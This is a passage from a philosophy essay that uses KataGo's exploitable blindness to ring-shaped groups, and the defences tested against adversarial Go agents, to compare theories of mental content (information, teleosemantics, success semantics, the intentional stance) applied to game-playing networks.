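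This procedure is correct for every group without a loop, if the network has enough layers. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, are common enough that a network could learn to treat them separately. Large loops are so rare that getting them wrong would barely affect its results in training.

KataGo's inputs include liberty counts, but a network could receive correct counts and still make Wu's mistake when it works out how safe a large group is. According to Wang and colleagues, those inputs address an older problem in which Go programs sometimes failed to notice that a player could capture a very large group on the next move. The current number of liberties does not determine who wins a fight that will last another twenty moves. Input counts can also have an upper limit. The network in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, for example,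 receives the same signal for eight liberties as for any larger number.

The paired positions are good evidence for part of the hypothesis, that closing the loop affects KataGo's evaluation. Both positions had the same liberty counts, so those inputs cannot explain the difference. Whether the network counts liberties repeatedly is still a conjecture, because the comparison of activations did not test for an inflated count.

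Double counting also can't explain all of KataGo's mistakes about large groups. Partway through its training, the adversary was already beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were running out of liberties. Most of those groups were not rings.

In the invented network, giving C one extra liberty raises A's total after ten layers by 1 in the line and by 6 in the ring. Researchers could test the conjecture by looking in KataGo for a quantity that tracks the liberties of ordinary large groups, then checking whether one more liberty on a ring raises that quantity by several. They would have to exclude any count that KataGo merely copies from its input, since that count is correct for rings too.

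### Defences that work until the next adversary

In December 2022, Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training. About 0.08% of self-play games then started with the attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But the adversary started winning again when Wang and colleagues trained it further against this version.

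In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the other, they trained a new Go program whose network was a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points. The table shows how often each defended program lost to adversaries trained against it.

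| Defence | Search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Same, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, one newly trained adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

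A retrained program usually beats the adversary it trained against but loses to a new one that makes a slightly different ring. One adversary made the ring longer and larger, while another kept the group inside it very small. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally well. The retrained programs seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring rather than a rule that covers them all.

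The vision transformer result makes it less likely that convolution causes the errors. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a more likely cause, since the program only plays against an opponent that evaluates positions the way it does. Double counting is still a possible explanation, because a transformer could also learn to add up liberties one stone at a time.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) attribute these errors to convolution, because it is designed to detect local patterns. They trained two networks on human games, one convolutional and one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the adversary's games, the mixed network's mean squared error in recognising rings was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional one. What they call the attack probability was 23.91% for the mixed network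 and 70.44% for the convolutional one. This suggests that the architecture makes some difference, but a fixed set of games is an easier test than an adversary that adapts to the new network. Several earlier defences had passed tests on fixed games but failed against an adaptive adversary.

### A false verdict or a missing one

Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. Each defence failed against new kinds of ring, which supports this claim. But a network could fail to represent the ring as a ring and still represent the group as safe, just as a person can fail to notice that a bridge is cracked and believe that it will hold.

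KataGo's mistake about the group's safety could have at least two explanations. The network might have an internal state that represents the group as safe, in which case that state is false. Or it might have no state that represents the safety of such groups, so that its evaluation depends only on the rest of the board.

KataGo's high estimate of its chances doesn't tell us which explanation is right. Suppose the rest of the board gives it log odds of 3 of winning. A state that represents the group as safe adds 2, one that represents it as doomed subtracts 8, and the absence of any such state adds nothing:

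| What the network represents about the group | Log odds | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| It is doomed | −5 | 0.7% |
| It is safe | 5 | 99.3% |
| Nothing | 3 | 95.3% |

Breaking the ring could move the network from either of the last two rows to the first. In both cases, KataGo's estimate would collapse.

A researcher could start by training a linear probe on groups without loops to predict whether a group will survive. If the probe classified cyclic groups that will be captured as safe, with its usual confidence, that would favour the first explanation. But a probe outputs a classification even when the network has no corresponding state. KataGo's own prediction of who will own each point has the same limitation, and it plays no part in choosing moves.

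Activation patching would provide better evidence. A researcher would run KataGo on a position with a closed ring and copy in activations from the paired position with a broken ring, where the network registers the danger. The two positions are nearly identical, like those used to study Leela Zero's ladders, and have the same best moves. If KataGo then defended the ring, that would show that the patched activations affect its play. This alone would not satisfy Harding's criterion of Misrepresentation, because the patch might have corrected a false state or supplied a missing one.

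A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by erasing the state. They would find the activations that affect how KataGo treats ordinary groups in danger, and set them to a neutral value while it evaluates the closed ring. In the example, this would lower the log odds from 5 to 3 if the network represented the ring as safe, and leave them at 3 if it represented nothing. The same edit would also have to lower the log odds for ordinary groups that are safe and raise them for those that are doomed.

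*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) tests networks that generate sequences of moves. One attacker in the paper always chooses the legal move that maximises the error of a probe for the board state. A Go version could find more positions for these tests by maximising the error of the probe for a group's survival instead. If KataGo blundered mainly in the positions this attacker found, with or without rings, that would be evidence that the probe had found a state that contributes to the blunders.

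### A sound rule outside its range

Even if these tests showed that KataGo has a state that makes it treat the ring as safe, a third description would still be possible, in which the network follows a sound rule outside the range where it works. In the invented network, A's total of 21 is the wrong number of liberties but the correct sum of the reports that reached A. As with the thermostat in the sun, the wiring alone does not settle whether the state is about the number of liberties or the sum of the reports.

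A's total always matches the sum of the reports, but it matches the number of liberties only when the group has no loop. If a state were about whatever it correlates with best, A's total would be about the sum of the reports, and so true even for the ring. Merely correlating with the number of liberties can't make a state false, because a mismatch only weakens the correlation. To call the total false, we need a reason to think it is supposed to match the number of liberties, and theories of content differ on what could provide one.

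One possible reason is how the rest of the network uses the total. If later layers treat 21 like 21 real liberties, KataGo will leave the ring undefended, and a false state about liberties explains why. The sum of the reports explains this only if we add that later layers use it as a number of liberties. A defender of the third description can reply that those layers are also following a sound rule, since the sum equalled the number of liberties in nearly all the games KataGo learned from.

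## Four theories of content applied to the same states

In the invented Go network, later layers treat a total of 21 as 21 real liberties. Whether this makes the total false depends on what determines a state's content. According to success semantics, content depends on the conditions under which the resulting action would succeed. Of its three main rivals, one bases content on what the state correlates with, another on the function for which evolution or training preserved the state, and the third on the interpretation that best predicts the agent's behaviour.

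### Information and the problem of error

On an informational theory, a state is about whatever it carries information about. A researcher can therefore study content by measuring correlations, without first deciding what the agent wants. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, a state carries the information that p only if it makes p certain, given suitable background conditions.

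The theory has trouble explaining how a state can be wrong. Suppose a state occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state correlates perfectly with "dog, or horse in bad light", so if correlation determines what the state is about, it isn't wrong when the animal sees the horse. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a related difficulty. The chain of causes from the dog to the state also includes reflected light and an image on the retina, and correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the state is about.

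*Use and usability* uses the example of a brain area that responds to faces to illustrate the problem. If the area responded in the same way to electrical sockets that look like faces, its activity would carry information about "a face or something face-like". The response to a socket is an error only if we assume a task, such as recognising other people.

Dretske used learning to explain how a state can be false. In one version of his theory, a state represents what it carried information about by the end of the period in which the animal learned to use it. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of that period. For many neural networks, it ends when engineers stop adjusting the parameters. KataGo is a less clear case, because its developer kept training new versions and added ring positions to the training.

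In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave learning a larger role. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the resulting conditions for an output to count as an action:

1. An internal state R correlates with some feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

For example, a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty may learn to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that red pellets cause. That state now has the function of indicating red pellets, so it is false if a red bead causes it. The philosopher Stephen Stich writes that, on Dretske's account, such a state is "a belief, or at least a proto-belief".

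### Functions from evolution and from learning

Teleosemantics bases content on function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood explains why hearts persisted, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. In the same way, a state can have the function of representing a fly even when there is no fly.

Ruth Millikan derives content mainly from the part of the system that uses a representation, which she calls the consumer. Papineau illustrates this with monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call, look up at another, and look down at a third. The first call is true if there is a leopard, because climbing a tree then helps a monkey survive. Millikan's theory is close to success semantics, but it takes the standard of success from natural selection instead of from the monkey's desires.

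Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, discusses the state that makes a frog flick its tongue at a fly. She denies that the state is about a dark speck or a shadow on the retina, because neither explains how flicking the tongue helped frogs survive and reproduce. She accepts that this explanation leaves it vague whether the state is about a fly, food for frogs or certain protein molecules.

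Karen Neander bases content on the part of the system that produces the state. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) quotes her definition, on which a perceptual state has the function of carrying information about a type of stimulus if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to stimuli of that type. For the frog, these stimuli are the visible features of its prey. If a lead pellet with the same features flies past, the frog's state is false on Millikan's theory but could be true on Neander's.

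Game agents did not evolve, so a theory that relied on evolution alone would give their states no content. Nicholas Shea avoids this by allowing learning from feedback to create the functions on which content depends. Landau and Keren explain his view using Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as he learns from his successes and failures. An untrained network is in a similar position, because training has not yet preserved any of its weights for their effects.

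### Goals from reinforcement learning

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier, meets them by learning to output "panda" when its activations form a pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. In training it receives the correct label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next.

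A DQN agent playing Atari is different on both counts. It learns only how the score changed, and its button presses affect the screens it will see. After each press it adjusts its estimate Q of the return by a fraction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the press just made, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best press in the new situation. Suppose moving up earns nothing immediately, its old estimate is 4, and it leads to a situation where the best press has an estimate of 10. With γ = 0.99, the result is 0 + 9.9 − 4 = 5.9, so the estimate for moving up rises. Repeated updates pass credit back from a point to the earlier moves that made it possible.

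Butlin concludes that reinforcement learning produces agents with goals, because it selects outputs for their contribution to later reward. Such an agent keeps its goals after training stops, since its training history still explains what it does. A network trained by supervised learning to copy all of the agent's button presses would have no goals, even though it played identically.

This gives success semantics a standard of success that comes from the agent's history rather than from a researcher's stipulation. It also favours the view that the CoinRun agent fails at its goal when it runs past the moved coin.

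But Whyte's theory requires an internal state that combines with a belief to cause an action, and a goal in Butlin's sense is not such a state. Butlin says his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His account also seems to exclude the agent in the three-column game, which makes one move per round and can't affect the next ball. He says systems are generally not agents if they only learn which option brings the most reward in a situation that never changes.

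KataGo's training combines the two kinds of learning. Its policy network learns to match the search's choices, much as AlexNet learns to match labels. But in self-play, the program's own moves affect both the positions it sees and the results it learns from. Since Butlin attributes goals to whole systems, it makes more sense to attribute the goal of winning to KataGo as a whole than to its policy network.

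Rusanen and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to defend talk of representation, but for different states. They argue that value estimates represent expected reward, and that forward models, which predict the result of an action, represent possible future states. These states are for finding good actions, so Rusanen and colleagues assess them by reward and not by how accurately they describe the world. A defender of success semantics would reply that the two standards are connected. If a state leads to reward only when the ball is low, that is a reason to give it the truth condition that the ball is low.

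### Interpretation from the outside

To take Daniel Dennett's intentional stance toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, if this predicts its behavior well enough, the system has those beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it. We attribute a false belief when that best explains an unhelpful action.

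Dennett requires an interpretation to capture a real pattern in the behaviour, not just to be convenient. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) borrows his test, by which a description captures a real pattern if it is shorter than a list of all the data and predicts clearly better than chance. "KataGo thinks its ring is safe" is much shorter than a list of the moves KataGo plays, and it predicts that KataGo will play elsewhere.

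Dennett compares minds to a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. If its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, it will enter the same physical state when it accepts that coin. Once somebody has chosen the machine to accept the local coin, an American quarter becomes a kind of fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that human beliefs depend on purpose in the same way, and that when two interpretations have equally good support, no further fact settles which is right.

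### Three states under each theory

The theories can be compared on three states from earlier sections, each on an occasion when the agent does badly:

- **Pong.** The opponent's paddle has frozen near the bottom of the screen and the ball is near the top. State L, which normally occurs when the opponent's paddle is low, makes the agent lower its own paddle.
- **Sokoban.** The network has stored the push "right from A3". The agent makes the push, and the box gets stuck.
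- **KataGo.** State G occurs for ordinary safe groups and also for a ring that the opponent can capture. It leads KataGo to play elsewhere.

Only the Sokoban state has been located inside a network. L is inferred from how Pong agents play when the opponent freezes, and KataGo may have no state like G.

| Theory | L in Pong | Stored push in Sokoban | G in KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | The opponent's paddle is low: true | The agent will make this push: true | The group is safe or is a ring: true |
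| Dretske, with learning | The ball is low: false | This push leads towards a solution: false | The group is safe: false |
| Success semantics | The ball is low: false | This push leads towards a solution: false | The group needs no defence now: true at first, then false |
| Millikan | The ball is low: false | An instruction that the agent carries out, and a false description of the board | The group is safe, or needs no defence now |
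| Neander | The opponent's paddle is low: true | Her definition of perceptual content does not apply directly | Depends on which features the earlier layers learned to respond to |
| Intentional stance | The agent believes that the ball is low: false; or it only wants to stay level with the opponent | The agent intends the push and wrongly believes that it will help | KataGo believes that the group is safe: false |

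In the Pong case, L occurs whenever the opponent's paddle is low. The ball is usually low too, but the paddle follows it with a small delay, so L does not guarantee that the ball is low. On a strict informational theory, L is therefore about the paddle. The best argument for this verdict is that most of the tested agents seem to follow the paddle when the two cues separate, as the verdict predicts.

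Lowering the agent's own paddle earned points in training because the ball was there, and the other paddle's height doesn't explain that success. Success semantics and Millikan's theory therefore make L about the ball, and so does Dretske's later theory if we ask which correlation explains the reward. Some bacteria provide a similar case. They contain tiny magnets that point towards magnetic north, which in their natural waters also leads down, away from harmful oxygen. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, Millikan's theory implies that the magnets represent the direction away from oxygen, not magnetic north.

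L might also have two functions. A Pong agent that aims its shots away from the opponent needs information about the opponent's position. If L helped the agent both to meet the ball and to aim, training would have preserved L because it carried two kinds of information, which almost always agree. Millikan allows for such cases and calls their content equivocal. There might then be no answer to whether L is true when the opponent freezes.

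When a Sokoban push works, all the theories can describe it as accurate or successful in some way. They differ when the agent carries out a bad push. The stored push carries information about the agent's own future, because it helps to cause that future. But on Dretske's later theory, the content must be a feature of the environment that explains why the agent learned to act on such states. The obvious candidate is a board on which the push leads towards a solution, which is almost the same content as under success semantics. Millikan can accept both contents if the stored push is a pushmi-pullyu representation.

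Applied to KataGo, Dretske's definition requires that the probability of what G represents, given G, be exactly 1. Suppose G occurred in 10,000 training positions, of which 9,990 contained a safe group and 10 a doomed ring. Given G, the probability that the group is safe is 0.999, so the definition is met only by the content "safe or a doomed ring", which has a probability of 1. On Dretske's later theory, G can still mean that the group is safe, because the 9,990 safe groups explain why the network learned to play elsewhere when G occurred.

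For success semantics, the timing of KataGo's mistake also matters. In the game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could still have saved its ring until move 189, so if G made it play elsewhere at move 150, that move alone need not have lost the game. The move then gives G the truth condition "this group needs no defence now", which was still true. If G also raises KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, this second use narrows the content. The estimate is accurate only if the ring survives, which favours the content "this group is safe".

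KataGo's error is also reliable, since different people and programs can produce it again and again. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty with such errors. Her main example is colour. If objects had no colours, our colour experiences would all be wrong in the same way each time. KataGo is an easier case for these theories, because G would be right about ordinary groups, and those successes in training could fix its content. If G had been wrong about every group in training, nothing in that history would connect it with safety.

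### Is training a kind of selection?

Natural selection works on a population whose members have different traits and leave different numbers of offspring. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts the weights of one network a little at a time, with no rival networks or offspring. If teleosemantics requires competition between variants, ordinary training does not provide it.

Butlin accepts that the analogy is imperfect but thinks the two processes share what matters. Each involves something with features that can persist or change, an environment that supplies inputs, outputs that affect the environment, and feedback that determines which features persist. In both, a feature exists because of what earlier versions of it did.

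But something can persist because of its effects without having a function. In a well-known example that Butlin repeats, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Shea lists the processes that can create functions instead of looking for a general definition that excludes the leak. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome in varied conditions. Training a game agent seems to qualify for the same reason.

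Even so, training doesn't shape every part of every agent. Norton's Pong agents learned to win with encoders whose random weights never changed, so no feedback gave the encoders the function of responding to anything. Their activations would have no content on Neander's theory. Millikan's theory is also hard to apply, because it requires the producer and the consumer of a representation to evolve together, according to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*. Dretske's later theory fits these agents best, because it allows for a state that already correlates with something useful before learning connects it to an action, like the state of the bird's visual system.

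It is also unclear how far a function extends beyond the cases that shaped it. Millikan points out that the human digestive system was designed to digest chocolate mousse, although it wasn't selected for digesting mousse in particular. If training gave KataGo the function of judging whether groups are safe, then that function includes judging rings, however few appeared in training. But if training gave it only the function of judging groups without loops, then G is used outside its range when applied to a ring and need not be false. KataGo's wins in self-play are compatible with both descriptions, since almost all large groups in those games had no loop.

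### The screen, the memory or the ball

The ball in an Atari game is not a physical object. An agent's state that tracks the ball might be about the pixels on the screen, the coordinates in the console's memory or the ball in the game.

Researchers could distinguish content about the pixels from the other candidates by changing only the image that the agent receives. They could draw the ball 20 pixels too low while the game continues with the ball in its real position. An agent that follows the drawn ball will lower its paddle and miss. Its state would be true if it is about the pixels and false if it is about the ball. Theories that tie content to success favour the ball, because the drawn pixels don't determine whether the paddle will meet it. Millikan rejects the shadow on the frog's retina as the content of the frog's state for the same reason.

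No similar test can separate the ball from its stored coordinates, because changing the coordinates moves the ball. Choosing between them is like choosing between "fly" and "food for frogs", where Millikan thinks the causal explanation leaves the content vague. She insists that such vagueness is local. We may be unable to choose between "the ball is low" and "the stored height is low", but that doesn't make the content of all the agent's other states unclear.

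Rusanen and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether such states concern the real world. In reinforcement learning, "environment" means the formally defined world in which the algorithm acts, and they argue that a forward model represents this artificial world and not the physical one. Even if the artificial world represents a real leaf and a real hand, it doesn't follow that the model does. This matters more for a robot that learned in a simulator than for a Pong agent, because Pong's artificial world is the game itself, and the ball is part of the game.

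### Does interpretation need evidence from inside?

According to Dennett, we can interpret a system without looking inside it. As Millikan explains Dennett's view, two systems could behave equally rationally even if one looked up its responses in an enormous table and the other processed sentences internally. This approach suits game agents because their moves are much easier to observe than their computations.

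Millikan objects that a system's past behaviour doesn't by itself justify predicting that it will keep behaving rationally. She imagines finding marks on the corner of a sheet of paper that match a few streets in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, she argues, a few rational actions are good evidence that more will follow only if evolution or learning shaped the system to act rationally.

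Pong agents' behaviour in ordinary games supports the interpretation that they track the ball and try to return it, but that interpretation predicts the wrong result when the opponent freezes. Dennett could reply that play against a frozen opponent is more behaviour, and that we should revise the interpretation to fit it. The revised interpretation, that the agents try to stay level with the opponent, still doesn't require examining the network's internals.

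An interpreter who uses only the network's moves has more trouble with Leela's forgotten chess puzzles, because he can't distinguish these, where later layers overrode the winning line, from puzzles where the network never found it. Someone who thinks internal states have content of their own can say that in the forgotten puzzles the network represented the winning line and failed to act on it.

If each internal state has its own content, the states may not be consistent with one another. Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026) that this matters for agency. Interpreting a system from its behaviour already requires some coherence, because it depends on finding a sensible pattern in what the system does. A theory of real internal representations has to add this requirement. Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants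 both food and the respect of friends. If the person's priorities kept changing, each action would undo the last, however well the person calculated at each moment. Shea concludes that agency comes in degrees and depends partly on how consistent a system keeps its goals and representations.

The inhibition between incompatible pushes in the Sokoban agent is a simple mechanism of this kind, and it gives the agent some unity in choosing a route. The CoinRun agents seem less unified, because their actions did not match their value estimates.

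### From truth conditions to beliefs

A state can have a truth condition without being a belief, as with the alarm calls that Papineau describes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that belief requires both internal representations and dispositions to act, with actions stable enough for goals to explain them. Game agents meet the second condition more easily than language models do, at least within their games, because they choose actions and their training rewards the results.

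Dennett adds that a state is more like a belief the more kinds of situations the system uses it in, especially if the system uses it as a premise for further reasoning. L in Pong is therefore a poor candidate for a belief if it only moves the paddle. Millikan doubts that "belief" and "desire" are useful terms for a frog's tongue-flick, which she prefers to call a reflex, and the same may be true for an agent that merely follows the opponent's paddle.

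A stored push in Sokoban does more, because it guides a later action and also affects which other routes the network keeps. G would come close to a belief if KataGo combined it with other information to choose a move, estimate its chance of winning and decide which fights to start. Researchers would have to find G and trace its effects before claiming that KataGo uses it this way.

### Can we do without content?

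Some philosophers think none of this requires content. Rusanen and colleagues discuss the enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that a person can chase and grasp a leaf in the wind without representing it. On their view, the act is directed at the leaf, but no internal state has content about the leaf that could be false.

The disagreements in the table strengthen the case for applying this view to game agents. A researcher who has a Pong network's weights, the screen and the rules of the game can calculate every move the agent will make, apart from any random choices. When the opponent freezes, L is true under one theory and false under another, but both theories are compatible with the same paddle movements. The statement "L follows the opponent's paddle, which usually follows the ball" seems to explain both the agent's wins and its losses without mentioning truth.

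Defenders of content can reply that a list of causes doesn't show what different failures have in common. KataGo loses long rings, short rings and rings around tiny groups, in games with very different moves. If it has a state like G, "KataGo represents doomed rings as safe" describes all these cases. If that description is right, correcting G should improve KataGo's defence, while correcting an unrelated state should not.

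A deflationist can keep these predictions by saying that KataGo responds to doomed rings as it responds to safe groups. This describes the same pattern without calling any state false, but it gives no reason to regard the response to the ring, rather than the response to the safe group, as the mistake. The deflationist will say that the standard for what counts as a mistake comes from people, who set the rules and care who wins. For Millikan, Shea and Butlin, it comes from the history that shaped the system. KataGo's weights have their present values partly because playing elsewhere helped it win when its groups really were safe. Deflationists can accept this history but deny that it makes any of KataGo's states false.
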